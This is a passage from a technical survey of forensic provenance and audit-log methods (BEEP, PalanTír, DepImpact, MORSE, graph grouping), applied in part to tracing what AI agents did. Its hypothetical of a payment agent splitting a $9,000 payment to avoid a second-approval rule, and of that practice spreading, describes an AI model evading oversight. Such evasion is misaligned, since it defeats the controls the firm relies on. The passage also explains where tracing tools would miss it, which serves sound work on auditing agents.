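A reviewer could also skip the sub-agents' traces. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues analyzed, sub-agents accounted for 89% of the tokens, and reading the other 11% would take about 72 hours. The reviewer would see what the main agent asked for and what the sub-agents reported, but not what the sub-agents did.

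Dividing the transcripts among several people shortens the wait but makes connections between transcripts harder to see. Sixty-five reviewers could each read 20 of the 1,300 transcripts in 1,000 hours, about half a working year. However, the same person would read both transcripts in only 12,350 of the 844,350 possible pairs, or 1.5%. For the rest, the reviewers would depend on one another's notes. Those notes have the same weakness as the summary in an agent's compacted context, because the writer doesn't yet know which details will matter.

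How much a person has to read also depends on what they want to find out. An investigator looking for a cause can stop after finding one, but someone who wants to be sure that no agent misled another during the run has to read the whole log, which takes the full 650 hours. Even then, they can find gaps in the log only by comparing it with an outside record, such as a bank statement or the supplier's own copy of the quote.

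## Recording dependencies more finely

Recording dependencies in more detail can reduce how much people have to read. If a log shows which input a program was working on when it produced an output, a backward trace from that output can leave out the other inputs. Execution partitioning provides this detail by dividing a long-running process into units.

### How BEEP divides a program

Lee and colleagues built BEEP, a system that partitions Linux programs without needing their source code. Long-running programs usually spend most of their time in a loop, waiting for an event, handling it and waiting again. The 94 that Lee and colleagues examined, from web servers to text editors, all worked this way. Each pass through the loop tends to handle one request, email or mouse click, so BEEP treats each pass as a unit.

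BEEP has to find the right loops among thousands. It runs the program a few times on typical tasks and keeps loops that handle input or output and are not deeply nested. Nine of Firefox's 25,564 loops qualified, as did three of the 5,513 in the email program Pine. BEEP looks one level below the outermost loops because, in programs like Pine, the main loop repeats only when the user leaves a screen. If BEEP used only the main loop, reading 50 emails without leaving the inbox would produce a single unit.

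Some jobs take more than one unit. In the Apache web server, one thread accepts a request and puts it in a queue, and another thread picks it up and replies. The request passes through the program's own memory, so the operating system's log doesn't show the connection. During the trial runs, BEEP therefore looks for objects in memory that one unit writes and another reads. Apache's units also share a buffer of log messages, which would connect every unit to every other, so BEEP keeps an object only if each pass through the loop has its own copy, as with the record of a request. In Firefox, 671 instructions touched memory in a way that could link units, but BEEP needed to monitor only two.

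BEEP then edits the program file so that the program makes a special system call whenever a unit starts or one of the monitored instructions runs. The ordinary audit log records these calls. When an investigator picks a starting event, BEEP reads the log backward from that event and adds to the trace any unit that produced the item being traced, along with whatever that unit had read. If the unit took an object from memory, BEEP looks further back for the unit that put it there and adds that unit's inputs. It leaves the rest of the process out of the trace.

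One staged theft shows why the links through memory matter. An employee opened three secret files and two web pages in the text editor Vim, pasted text from one secret file into one of the pages, and downloaded that page at home. The ordinary log linked all three files to both pages, and the pages to 38 network connections. BEEP had recorded the copy and paste between two units of Vim, so its graph contained only one secret file, the stolen page and one home address, with six edges instead of 51.

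With one item per unit, the process that read and wrote 100 items has 100 dependencies instead of 5,050, and all of them are real. A trace through three such stages contains three items instead of about a million. If each unit covers k rounds of reading and writing, the conservative rule still applies inside the unit, so n rounds give

(n / k) × k(k + 1)/2 = n(k + 1)/2 dependencies.

If each unit contained k rounds, precision would be 2/(k + 1), so units of ten rounds would give 550 dependencies and a precision of 18%. Precision depends on the length of a unit, not on how long the process has been running, so a browser open for a month need not produce a worse trace than one opened an hour ago.

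In Lee and colleagues' tests, BEEP's recording slowed programs by less than 1.4% and enlarged the log by 12% on average, though by 37% for Firefox. The trial runs are 10 to 200 times slower than normal use, but they take place before the program goes into service. If nobody has prepared a program this way, BEEP treats its whole process as one unit.

### Alternatives to event loops

Units based on event loops can be too small. In *MPI*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues applied BEEP to five minutes of browsing in Firefox. The graph had thousands of nodes because every scroll and mouse movement counted as a unit. With their own system, developers mark the parts of the source code that represent a task, such as a browser tab, and the compiler adds the recording instructions. For Firefox, which has about eight million lines of code, 36 marks were enough for the compiler to find 6,867 places that needed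 instructions.

Developers can mark several kinds of task in the same program. The graph for a file server that had exposed classified files had 962 nodes with BEEP's units, which were single commands. It had 224 when Ma and colleagues divided the activity by connection and 78 when they divided it by user. Grouping by user helps an investigator who wants to know who took the files, but it shows less about which command did what. Marking a program took minutes to hours, with help from a tool that suggests where to put the marks. *autoMPI* (Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues, 2022) set out to automate this step. The larger obstacle is that marking a program requires its source code, and according to *PalanTír* (Zeng, Zhang and Liang, 2022), no software vendor is considering shipping programs with such recording built in.

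Taint tracking follows the data itself instead of using units. It labels each input and passes the label on whenever the program copies the data or calculates with it. When the program writes a file, the labels show which inputs went into it. This is precise but slow, because the tracker has to follow individual instructions. In its usual form, it also misses influence that doesn't involve copying the data or calculating with it, as when a program reads "yes" in one file and therefore writes "approved" in another.

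Record and replay postpones most of that work. The computer saves enough information to repeat a run exactly, and an investigator later applies taint tracking to the replay. *RAIN* (Ji, Downing and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to track information flow on demand. Inam and colleagues point out that an investigator can then choose the level of detail after the attack. Zeng and colleagues consider record and replay impractical for most organizations because it takes a lot of time and storage and can severely slow programs that run on several processor cores.

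PalanTír uses a feature of Intel processors that records which branches a program takes. It uses this record to reconstruct the instructions that ran and follow the data between system calls. It saves time by working out in advance how each block of instructions moves data. In one staged attack, an administrator's download tool had contacted about 100 addresses, and PalanTír identified the one that had supplied a malicious script.

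PalanTír doesn't alter programs, but on a server in the team's lab it produced between 98 and 112 gigabytes of processor records a day. Keeping these records for six months, the minimum that Xu and colleagues recommend for security logs, would take about 18 terabytes per machine. Zeng and colleagues suggest deleting the records once the analysis is done, but then nobody can repeat the analysis with different settings.

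Other systems use information that the computer already produces. Many programs write their own logs, which include details such as email addresses that are hard to recover from system calls. *OmegaLog* (Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues, 2020) combines these logs with the system log and uses them to divide a process into units. The results depend on how well the developers chose what to log, and Zeng and colleagues say this varies widely.

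In *ProPatrol*, Milajerdi, Eshete and colleagues (2018) infer the boundaries from system calls alone. They repeat an action, such as opening a tab, and look for the longest sequence of calls that appears every time. When the same sequence appears in a real log, ProPatrol starts a new unit. It identified the right unit in all five test attacks. However, it works only for programs that already keep their tasks apart, as Chrome does with websites, and it assumes that only one task is active at a time. Background activity could therefore end up in the wrong unit.

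Tracing an attack from one machine to another creates a similar problem, because connecting two computers' graphs at every network connection adds many false dependencies. *HADES* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2024) uses Windows logon sessions instead. It traces activity within one session, then moves to the session on another machine that started it. Windows sometimes labels new activity with an old session's number, so HADES corrects these numbers first. It covers intruders who move between machines with stolen credentials, but not those who break into the next machine through a flaw in its software.

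In their 2026 study of a commercial Windows product, Liu and colleagues left 80 hand-picked service programs out of the graphs. Services such as Microsoft's antivirus program qualified because separate exchanges with them did not affect one another and they could not pass data on to a file or network connection. For services like the Windows file explorer, which did not qualify, they matched each input with an output that followed soon afterward. Together with two methods for simplifying the data items, these steps made the graphs 91% to 98% smaller.

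| System | What separates one unit from another | What it needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEEP | A pass through an event loop | Trial runs and an edited program file | Under 1.4% slower |
| MPI | A task, such as a browser tab | Source code and developers' marks | Under 1% slower for most programs |
| PalanTír | No units; it follows data through instructions | An Intel processor and advance analysis of each program | 3.7% slower on common programs; about 100 GB a day |
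| OmegaLog | The program's own log messages | Programs with useful logs | 12% slower |
| ProPatrol | A sequence of system calls | Programs that keep tasks apart, and sample runs | Under 2% slower |
| HADES | A logon session | Windows logon and system logs | No changes to programs |
| Liu and colleagues | An exchange with a service program | A list of services | Manual review of each service |

The researchers measured these slowdowns on different programs and machines, so small differences between the slowdowns mean little. Inam and colleagues rate recording inside applications as the most informative kind but say it isn't tamperproof. An intruder who gains enough control to alter a program can also alter what it records, so Lee and colleagues advise against trusting anything BEEP records after the first intrusion.

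### Finer recording for AI agents

The harness that runs an AI agent also works in a loop. It calls the model, runs a tool and calls the model again. But each pass normally includes the context from earlier passes, so a pass is not an independent unit the way a web request is.

Developers can divide the run by opening a span for each subtask, which records its start, its end and a link to the larger task it belongs to. The span shows which model and tool calls happened during the subtask, but not whether the agent used only information from that subtask. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls in ten equal subtasks. If each subtask starts with a fresh context, there are 550 possible dependencies between results and later steps, plus any that arise from information passed between subtasks. If the context carries over, all 5,050 remain possible, and someone who traces only within spans discards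 4,500 of them without checking any.

In the pump example, separate spans for the two bills would remove the electricity invoice from the trace of the pump payment, which would normally be an improvement. But suppose the payment agent had sent the pump money to the electricity company because that company's account number was still in the agent's context. The trace would then leave out the invoice that explained the mistake.

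A harness can also give every retrieved passage and tool result an identifier and ask the model to cite the ones it relied on. The identifier shows exactly which version of a document was in the context. The citation can reduce ten possible sources to one or two, although it is still the model's own report. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from information that influenced it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause a payment without justifying it. An auditor needs the supporting evidence to judge whether the payment was justified, and the influences to explain why it happened. Citations are better suited to judging whether it was justified.

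AgentTrails, the system that Wu and colleagues built, relies on what the agent did instead. If K(eⱼ) is the set of keys (identifiers, file paths and web addresses) in tool result j, and refs(cᵢ) is the set of references in the arguments of call i, it adds an edge from the result to the call when

K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(cᵢ) ≠ ∅ and j < i.

This rule would catch the misdirected pump payment if AgentTrails treated the account number as a key, because the number appears in both the electricity invoice and the payment call. In a real trace of a physics calculation, the graph showed several constants feeding into one intermediate value, which two later calculations used. The log listed these steps in order but did not show which depended on which.

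AgentTrails accepts a language model's changes to the graph only if they refer to existing items, respect the order of events and link a call to a piece of data. These checks rule out impossible edges, but an edge that is plausible but wrong can still pass. Wu and colleagues call their early results promising but give no accuracy figures.

Matching also misses dependencies that leave no shared text. Suppose the pump costs $9,000, and the payment agent has read a policy that requires a second approval for payments above $5,000. The agent makes two payments of $4,500 to avoid the rule. Neither payment call mentions the policy or its limit, so AgentTrails' exact matching doesn't connect the payments to the policy, which best explains why the agent split them.

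A context-removal test could find it. The investigator restores the context from just before the payment, deletes the policy and runs the step again with the payment tool disconnected. If the agent now proposes a single payment of $9,000, the policy probably influenced the original decision. One rerun is not enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. The investigator needs to compare how often the agent splits the payment with and without the policy:

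effect = P(split payment | full context) − P(split payment | context without the policy).

These tests come closest to showing that a step depended on an input, but they take a lot of computation. Testing 100 items with 20 reruns each, plus 20 reruns of the full context, takes 2,020 reruns for a single step. Small effects are still easy to miss. If removing an item changes the outcome in one run out of 20 on average, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 reruns will show a change.

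Duplicate information causes a different error. If the agent's instructions repeat the $5,000 limit, deleting the policy alone may change nothing, even though the agent relied on the rule. To detect this, the investigator would have to test deleting items in pairs, and 100 items form 4,950 pairs. The policy's earlier effects can also survive its deletion. If the agent had already written "pay in two parts" in its plan, removing the policy just before the payment would leave the plan in place. The investigator would have to rerun the task without the policy from a point before the agent wrote the plan.

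### False dependencies and missing ones

Finer recording can shorten a trace by removing false dependencies or by losing real ones, and the reader may not be able to tell which has happened. It takes time to examine a false dependency and rule it out. A missing dependency may make the trace end early, at something that looks like a plausible origin.

Lee and colleagues found two faults in TASER, an earlier system that divides a process at each read from the network. In their Firefox attack, TASER reduced the graph from 354 edges to 145, but the smaller graph still included the harmless emails and no longer included the path to the malicious one.

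BEEP can fail in a similar way if the trial runs leave out something that users later do. Lee and colleagues tested this with five programs and progressively smaller sets of trial runs, some of which exercised only 11% of a program's instructions. BEEP still found the same loops and the memory links it needed. But when Ma and colleagues used BEEP on Firefox, the chain from a malicious download broke at one web page because nobody had pressed the "Go back" button during the trial runs. The researchers knew that the chain should continue because they had staged the attack, but someone investigating a real attack might have taken that page for the source.

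PalanTír's advance analysis follows nested data and function calls only to a set depth. Both depths had to be at least two for it to get all four staged attacks right, and other programs might need greater depths.

Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with the Windows product's log. They first assumed that a program used a file only at the moment the log recorded. This usually worked for forward traces, but backward traces failed to find the real causes, so they assumed instead that the use could continue until the program ended. The graphs became much larger but no longer left out any flow that a full log would have contained. Their later matching of inputs and outputs by time brings back some of the risk, because the closest event may be the wrong one, as it was with Firefox's connection to Google.

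Small error rates add up over a long chain. Suppose a method keeps 99% of real dependencies and makes its mistakes independently. The chance that it keeps all 20 links in a chain is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one such chain in five would break. The method's recall, as usually measured, is still 99%, which doesn't show how often an investigator would fail to reach the cause.

It is safest to keep the coarse record as well and use the finer one to decide where to look first. If the finer trace ends at something that doesn't explain the result, an investigator can go back to the whole process at that point and consider its other inputs. For an AI agent, the coarse record is the full context at every step. If a firm keeps only the spans and citations, nobody can later discover that the payment agent had read the $5,000 rule, or rerun the payment without it.

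## Removing and ranking edges

Even a fine-grained log usually holds more events than an organization can store or a person can read. Software can delete some events before anyone queries the log, or it can rank the events a trace returns after an investigator picks a starting event. Deletion saves storage but is permanent. A poor ranking does less harm because the investigator can change the settings and run it again if the log still exists.

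### Deleting events that affect nothing later

LogGC, from the team that built BEEP, borrows the idea of garbage collection, in which a program frees memory that nothing uses any more. It deletes events that cannot have affected anything still on the computer. Suppose a word processor writes a temporary file, reads it back and erases it, and no other program ever opens it. The file's contents came from the word processor and went only back to it, so a backward trace from any surviving document still finds the same sources without these events.

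This reasoning doesn't account for data that has left the computer. An intruder might pack stolen documents into a temporary archive, send it to an outside address and then erase it. Nothing on the computer would then depend on the archive, but the transfer is what an investigator most wants to find. Inam and colleagues point out that the original LogGC removed activity on closed network connections, so it could delete the evidence of such a theft.

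### Merging repeated events

Logs are also repetitive, because a program may make hundreds of near-identical system calls to read one file. Xu and colleagues merge two events of the same type from item u to item v only if two conditions hold. Nothing may flow into u between the end of the first event and the end of the second, because the second event might then carry something new. Nothing may flow out of v between the start of the first event and the start of the second, because that output could depend on one event but not the other.

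In their example, a command shell reads the settings file inputrc from time 15 to 23 and again from 28 to 32. Nobody edits the file in between and the shell produces nothing, so the two reads are merged into one that lasts from 15 to 32. The shell also reads the file bashrc from 10 to 20 and again from 40 to 42. A text editor changes bashrc from 36 to 38, and the shell starts a download program from 36 to 37. Merging these two reads into one from 10 to 42 would make it look as if the edit could have affected the download, even though the shell did not read the edited file until 40, after the download program had started.

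On 31 computers at a research laboratory, this method removed 56% of the events on average, with 70% removed for web browsers on Linux but only 21% for databases. Xu and colleagues ran backward traces from 20,000 randomly chosen events, and the merged log gave the same connections as the full log in every trace. A looser version, which ignores the order of events inside a rapid burst by one program, raised the average reduction to 70% but added false connections to 45 of the traces.

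Xu and colleagues also tried merging all repeated events within ten seconds without checking the events in between. This saved less space than the strict method and added false connections to 2,778 traces, about 14%. Two of the ranking systems described below, DepImpact and SPARSE, still merge edges by a ten-second rule before ranking, and their designers cite Xu and colleagues for it.

### Deleting redundant connections

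In *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2018) go further and delete a connection if a trace would still return the same items without it. Suppose that in the pump purchase the payment agent had opened the supplier's quote at 10:32, just after receiving the approval. The payment run already depended on the quote through the order and the approval, so a direct connection between them would add nothing to the trace, and the software could delete it.

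The backward trace from the payment still includes the quote, but it no longer shows that the payment agent read the quote directly. That would matter if the quote contained a warning about changed bank details. Hossain, Wang and colleagues prove that their methods preserve the accuracy of forensic analysis while reducing the number of records by a factor of 4.5 to 17.5. But Inam and colleagues explain that this guarantees only that an analyst can still identify every item involved, not every event that directly links those items.

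### What deletion cost in tests

In *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring this loss by forensic validity, the extent to which a reduced log can still support an investigation. They plotted it against the space saved, with a separate point for each attack scenario, because a method may keep the evidence of one attack and lose that of another. Inam and colleagues cite the paper as finding that dependence-preserving compaction had deleted data relevant to attacks.

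Inam's team then rebuilt eight reduction methods and ran them on logs from Transparent Computing, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA in which hired attackers broke into monitored computers. They also trained DeepLog, which learns normal sequences of events and flags unusual ones, on one of these logs. DeepLog checked the log in one-second windows.

| Reduction method | Log removed | Attack windows found | False alarms |
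|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27 of 31 | 24 |
| LogGC | 9% | 27 of 31 | 24 |
| Strict merging (Xu and colleagues) | 22% | 25 of 31 | 29 |
| Dependence-preserving compaction, keeping traces in both directions | 90% | 4 of 28 | 63 |
| Dependence-preserving compaction, keeping backward traces | 92% | 4 of 28 | 78 |

The guarantees concern what a trace returns, so these results don't contradict them. DeepLog relies on the sequence of events, and deletion changes that sequence even where it leaves every trace intact. But an investigator needs a starting event, and detectors like DeepLog often supply it. If the detector raises no alert, nobody runs the trace. One remedy would be to run the detector on the full log before deleting anything.

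The test covers only about 30 attack windows in one log, so the difference between 27 and 25 may be chance, but the fall to four is too large to be. LogGC removed so little partly because it needs the events that mark when a program ends or closes a file, and this log lacks many of them. The amount removed also varied between logs. Dependence-preserving compaction removed more than 90% of one log and less than 60% of another.

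Compression saves space without deleting anything. In the same study, the common program gzip shrank the logs by 95.6%, compared with 90.7% for all eight reduction methods together. Using both saved 99.5%. A company with room for three days of logs could keep 32 days with reduction, 68 days with compression, or a year and a half with both.

Software has to unpack a whole gzip file before searching it, which made queries more than a thousand times slower. *SEAL* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces a form of compression that avoids most of this delay. Queries returned the same results as on the original log, and 89% of them ran faster. Compression is the safer first step for an organization that can't predict what it will need to explain.

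### Ranking by rarity

Given a starting event, software can prioritize the most promising parts of the trace. PrioTracker follows rare events before common ones and postpones items with very many connections, to find as much of the attack as possible in the time available. NoDoze scores whole paths instead of single events, because a series of steps can be unusual even if each step is fairly ordinary.

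NoDoze needs a profile of past activity. In simplified form, the frequency of a step e is

p(e) = times the source did this to this destination / times the source did this to any destination,

and the score of a path with n steps is

anomaly = 1 − p(e₁) × p(e₂) × … × p(eₙ).

Suppose a word processor opens a document and starts a command shell, which then contacts an unfamiliar address. If the past frequencies of these steps are 0.5, 0.01 and 0.02, their product is 0.0001 and the anomaly score is 0.9999. In a second path, the word processor opens a document and saves a copy, which a backup program then reads. If these steps have frequencies of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.36 and the score is 0.64. The first path therefore ranks higher.

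Multiplying frequencies alone would make every long path look suspicious. A path of fifty routine steps, each with a frequency of 0.9, would score about 0.005, so a usable score has to correct for path length.

The profile is harder to fix because harmless activity is often new. In the file-hiding attack that Fang and colleagues staged, a text-search program generated many events that had seldom appeared in the profile, so NoDoze kept them. It left 37,251 edges and still missed two of the twelve that explained the attack. PrioTracker left 114,614 and also missed two, but that comparison is less fair because PrioTracker is designed to prioritize what to search first, and Fang and colleagues used its priorities to discard edges.

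Relying on rarity can also fail because the attack itself looks ordinary. In one DARPA exercise, ransomware read and replaced a user's files much as a legitimate cleanup program would, while a routine backup was copying the same files.

Saito applied the idea in reverse by removing recurring harmless routines from the graph. Patterns learned from a few percent of a log reduced the search space by up to 52%. The method needs no model of attacks, but it works only if frequent activity is irrelevant.

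### Suspicion that fades

Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar's *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics* describes MORSE, which starts from where data came from. Every file, process and network address has an integrity tag from 0 (highly suspicious) to 1 (trusted), and anything below 0.5 counts as suspicious. Data from unknown addresses starts with a low tag. When a process reads a file with a lower tag than its own, the process's tag drops to match the file's.

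If suspicion spread without limit, it would soon cover most of the graph. MORSE therefore weakens it whenever a harmless program passes data on:

file's new tag = min(process's tag + 0.2, file's current tag).

Suppose a harmless program reads a file tagged 0 and writes a second file, another program reads that and writes a third, and so on. The new files are tagged 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the last of these is no longer treated as suspicious. The justification is that an attack along this route would need each file to exploit a flaw in the program that reads it, which is very unlikely to happen several times in a row.

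Suspicion also fades with time. If a harmless process has a tag of v₀ below 0.75, then after t seconds its tag is

0.75 − (0.75 − v₀) × 2^(−t / 0.25).

A tag of 0.15 rises to 0.45 in a quarter of a second and passes 0.5 shortly afterwards. Even a process that has read data tagged 0 stops being suspicious after about 0.4 seconds. Hossain and colleagues reason that malicious data takes over a program almost at once or not at all. If a program runs suspicious code, its tag does not rise this way, and everything it writes stays suspicious.

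MORSE was tested on ten types of attack from the DARPA exercises. Fading made the graphs 35 times smaller on average without losing any relevant item, and it cut the number of alarms by a factor of 11. One graph still had about 2,000 nodes because the compromised program, a login server, stayed in use for the rest of the recording. A graph drawn within ten minutes of the attack would have had 20 nodes. The settings leave some margin, but when the increase per step went above 0.25, MORSE began to miss attacks in which downloaded data passed through an intermediate channel before reaching a file.

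The argument about speed does not apply to AI agents. A language model can read false bank details and use them in a payment minutes later without anything taking over the program. With MORSE's settings, the agent's process would have lost its suspicious label long before the payment. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the timing follows from the formula.

### Scoring from the starting event back to its sources

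DepImpact, the system that Fang and colleagues built, needs neither a profile nor a list of suspicious addresses. It compares each edge e, from item u to item v, with the starting event p. The scores use the amount of data s, the time t and the number of edges at v:

- size = 1 / (|sₑ − sₚ| + 0.0001)
- time = ln(1 + 1 / |tₑ − tₚ|)
- concentration = edges out of v / edges into v

DepImpact scores an edge highly if it moved about as much data as the starting event, happened at nearly the same time and leads to an item with few other sources. It sorts the edges into two clusters and combines the three scores in the proportions that best separate the clusters. It gives higher weights to the edges in the smaller cluster, which is assumed to contain the attack.

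Next, DepImpact divides each weight by the total for all edges leaving the same item, so that an item's outgoing weights W add up to 1. The items in the starting event have an impact of 1, and the impact of any other item u is

I(u) = Σ I(v) × W(u, v), summed over every item v that u leads to.

If a download program sends 80% of its weight to a malicious file with an impact of 1, the program's impact is 0.8. An unknown address that sends 90% of its weight to the program then has an impact of 0.72, and a settings file that sends it 10% has an impact of 0.08. The rest of the weight in this example goes to items outside the trace, whose impact is 0. The published formula can rank the sources only if some weight leaves the trace, because otherwise repeated averaging would bring every impact to 1.

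DepImpact ranks the items where the trace begins, such as network addresses and original files. It then runs forward traces from the highest-ranked items and keeps only the edges that are also in the backward trace. It includes these items one at a time and stops when the next would add more than 1% of the original edges.

SPARSE, from Ying and colleagues, filters earlier. It keeps only events whose history leads back to a network address outside a trusted list, then scores each path from the starting event back to a source. Suppose event e comes just before event f on a path. Its score is

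score(e) = α × similarity(e, f) / Σ similarity(s, f),

where s stands for each of the events that could have led to f, and similarity compares their times and amounts of data. The factor α stops the scores from shrinking merely because f has many possible causes. A path's score is the average over its events, which avoids the penalty for length. SPARSE discards events that appear only on low-scoring paths.

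### One set of attacks, two sets of results

Fang and colleagues tested DepImpact on 15 attacks, ten of their own and five from DARPA. Ying and colleagues later tested SPARSE and DepImpact on the same 15, and both teams also tested NoDoze. The table gives averages per attack. Critical edges are those the researchers judged to be part of the attack.

| | Fang and colleagues | Ying and colleagues |
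|---|---|---|
| Edges in the full backward trace | 1,080,305 | 227,589 |
| Critical edges | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| PrioTracker: edges kept (critical edges missed) | 49,003 (2.0) | Not tested |
| NoDoze: edges kept (critical edges missed) | 16,778 (1.5) | 16,696 (2.0) |
| DepImpact: edges kept (critical edges missed) | 234 (0) | 2,487 (0.7) |
| SPARSE: edges kept (critical edges missed) | Not tested | 113 (0) |

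Each team found that its own system performed best. DepImpact kept ten times as many edges in the second study as in the first, and it missed 11 critical edges across five attacks, having missed none in the first study. One possible reason is that Ying and colleagues ran it with three sources for every attack, whereas Fang and colleagues let the number vary. The two teams also reported different sizes for the original traces and counted different edges as part of the attacks, so some of the difference does not come from the ranking.

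The figures for SPARSE also need some care. For one attack, the published table shows 47 edges after the first filter and 83 after the second, although the second filter can only remove edges.

Even in the best results, most of the remaining edges are background that the reader must sort through. About 4% of the edges that DepImpact kept in its designers' own test were critical, and about 12% of the edges that SPARSE kept were critical. A graph of 113 edges is nevertheless small enough for a person to examine.

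The choice of attacks affects the results too. Fang and colleagues left out phishing emails because clicking a link leaves few traces in this kind of log. Hossain and colleagues warn that researchers who create their own test attacks may favor their own methods, so they used only attacks by DARPA's independent team. The data from those attacks has gaps, though, because recording often began after background programs were already running.

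### Naming the stages of an attack

A short list of system calls can still be hard to interpret. HOLMES, by Milajerdi and colleagues, translates low-level events into named stages of an attack, using rules that match patterns in the graph to known techniques. One pattern might indicate an initial compromise, another the theft of administrator privileges, and another data exfiltration. When several connected patterns match, HOLMES draws a small graph of the stages. Some newer tools use a language model for this step.

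Suppose a program receives data from an unknown address, gains administrator rights, reads a password file and sends it to a second address. The log may record this as hundreds of events, but the reader would see three or four labeled steps. The labels are interpretations. A backup program that sends files to a new server may look much like data theft, so the reader needs to be able to see the events behind each label.

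HOLMES also depends on attacks having several recognizable stages. According to Hossain and colleagues, the ransomware in the DARPA exercise would be hard for it because the attacker logged in with a stolen password and went through only one stage. Someone also has to write the rules. Ying and colleagues consider this a heavy burden and say the rules still don't cover previously unknown flaws.

### When the important events are routine

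All these systems expect the important events to stand out from ordinary activity, although they look for different signs.

| System | What makes an event important |
|---|---|
| PrioTracker and NoDoze | It was rare in the past |
| MORSE | It is a short time and few steps away from untrusted data |
| DepImpact | It resembles the starting event and belongs to the smaller cluster |
| SPARSE | It follows from an outside connection and resembles the next event |
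| HOLMES | It matches a known stage of an attack |

Removing and ranking edges suits most break-ins because an intruder usually comes from outside and makes a computer do things it rarely does. In the 15 attacks, only about ten edges out of hundreds of thousands mattered. Even then, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) caution in *MARLIN* that ignoring common paths or limiting how far tags travel can discard necessary context and help attackers escape notice.

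The expectation holds much less well when an organization's routine conduct changes gradually. Suppose a firm's agents handle 100 purchases above $5,000 each month. In January, they split one of them into smaller payments to avoid the second approval, and by June they are splitting 60. If NoDoze updated its profile every month, the frequency of splitting would rise from 0.01 to 0.6, and the anomaly score of that step would fall from 0.99 to 0.4. With a profile fixed in January, the split payments would still stand out, but so would every harmless change since then.

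The origin of the practice would also be hard to find. Suppose it began with a note that one agent saved to shared memory 150 days before the payment under investigation. DepImpact's time score for that note would be about 3,600 times lower than for an event one hour before the payment, and there is no reason for the amounts of data to match. If the agent wrote the note from the firm's own documents, MORSE would never mark it as suspicious. SPARSE would leave it out because no outside connection led to it, and Ying and colleagues say their system does not cover insiders with legitimate access. HOLMES has no named stage for a gradual change in a firm's practices.

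None of the studies tested a case like this, so its difficulty is inferred from how the systems calculate their scores. The systems could still help if the change had started with a single unusual event, such as a forged message from outside. Otherwise, comparing how often the firm split payments each month would make more sense. That comparison needs a complete record of routine events, and a method like Saito's would remove many of them because they are frequent.

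## Grouping nodes into a smaller graph

Thousands of routine purchase records are too many to read one by one. Grouping makes the graph smaller by showing many similar events as one node with a count. The full log can stay in storage, so a reader who doubts a group can check the original records.

### How a grouped graph can mislead

A grouped graph starts from a rule that sorts every node into exactly one group. The rule might put together all runs by the same agent or all documents of the same kind. Cheney and Perera (2014), in *An Analytical Survey of Provenance Sanitization*, give the standard definition. If the groups are V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ, the grouped graph has one node for each of them, and

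Vᵢ → Vⱼ if x → y for some x in Vᵢ and some y in Vⱼ, with i ≠ j.

Edges inside a group disappear, but every dependency between nodes in different groups still has a path in the grouped graph. Grouping can also create paths that the original graph doesn't have. If a leads to b, and c leads to d, merging b with c suggests that a leads to d.

Suppose the firm buys a printer as well as the pump, and its agents handle each purchase in separate runs. The pump order leads to one approval run, and a different approval run leads to the printer's approval. If the rule merges runs by the same agent, the grouped graph contains the path

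pump order → approval agent → printer approval,

although the pump order had nothing to do with the printer.

Merging an agent's runs into one node undoes execution partitioning. With 100 purchases in separate runs, there are 100 real links from an order to its approval. A single node for the approval agent connects all 100 orders to all 100 approvals, which makes 10,000 apparent links. That is almost twice the 5,050 for an undivided process, where an investigator can rule out orders that arrived after an approval. A merged node has no single time, so the investigator can no longer rule out those orders.

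A grouping is sound if, whenever a path leads from group A to group B, the original graph has a path from at least one member of A to at least one member of B. The grouping above is unsound because the pump order never led to the printer's approval. Splitting the approval node would fix this. Merging the two orders into one node and the two approvals into another would also fix it, because at least one order led to an approval, but the graph would no longer show which order led to which approval. Even a sound grouping misleads a reader who assumes that every member of one group affected every member of the next.

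### Repairing unsound views

Much of the research on soundness concerns scientific workflows, in which the steps of a computation are set out in advance. A workflow view combines some of these steps into larger ones. *Detecting and resolving unsound workflow views for correct provenance analysis* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2009) describes how to find combined steps that misrepresent the flow of data and split them into as few sound parts as possible.

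In one simple check, a group passes if every member that receives something from outside the group leads to every member that sends something out, or is the same node. A group that passes cannot create a false path. The merged approval node fails because the run that received the pump order did not lead to the run that approved the printer. If every group passes, the grouping is sound, although some sound groupings fail the check.

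Finding the smallest repair is harder. Sun, Liu and colleagues explain in *WOLVES* that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Their tool therefore lets the user choose between two forms of correction. In *Generating sound workflow views for correct provenance analysis*, Liu, Davidson and Chen (2011) also build small sound views from scratch, starting from the tasks a user specifies.

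### Marking the steps that matter

Groups can also be based on the reader's interests. *Zoom∗UserViews* (Biton, Cohen-Boulakia and Davidson, 2007) presents ZOOM, a system that takes a workflow and a list of the steps a reader considers relevant. It builds a group around each relevant step and hides as much of the rest as it can. A good grouping should preserve all paths between relevant steps without adding new ones. ZOOM applies the same groups to the record of any run of the workflow.

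In their example, an eight-step workflow works out what a protein does by comparing it with related proteins. Joe and Mary both mark the steps that check annotations, align the protein sequences and build an evolutionary tree. Mary also marks a step that modifies the alignment. In one run, the workflow aligned the sequences, modified the alignment and aligned them again. Mary sees two rounds of alignment and the data passed to and from the modification step, while Joe sees a single round and none of that data. They therefore get different answers when they ask what a result came from.

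*Optimizing User Views for Workflows* (Biton, Davidson and colleagues) allows at most one relevant step per group, so that the group can take its meaning from that step. If the firm's owner marked sourcing and payment as relevant but not approval, the approval run would become part of another group, which would be a problem if the approval later turned out to be at fault. The owner can mark approval as relevant at any time and get a new graph, but would have to suspect it first.

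ZOOM also needs a workflow written in advance, which an AI agent often lacks because the model chooses each step as it goes. Cheney and Perera doubt that ZOOM would extend even to workflows with complicated branching.

### Merging nodes with similar histories

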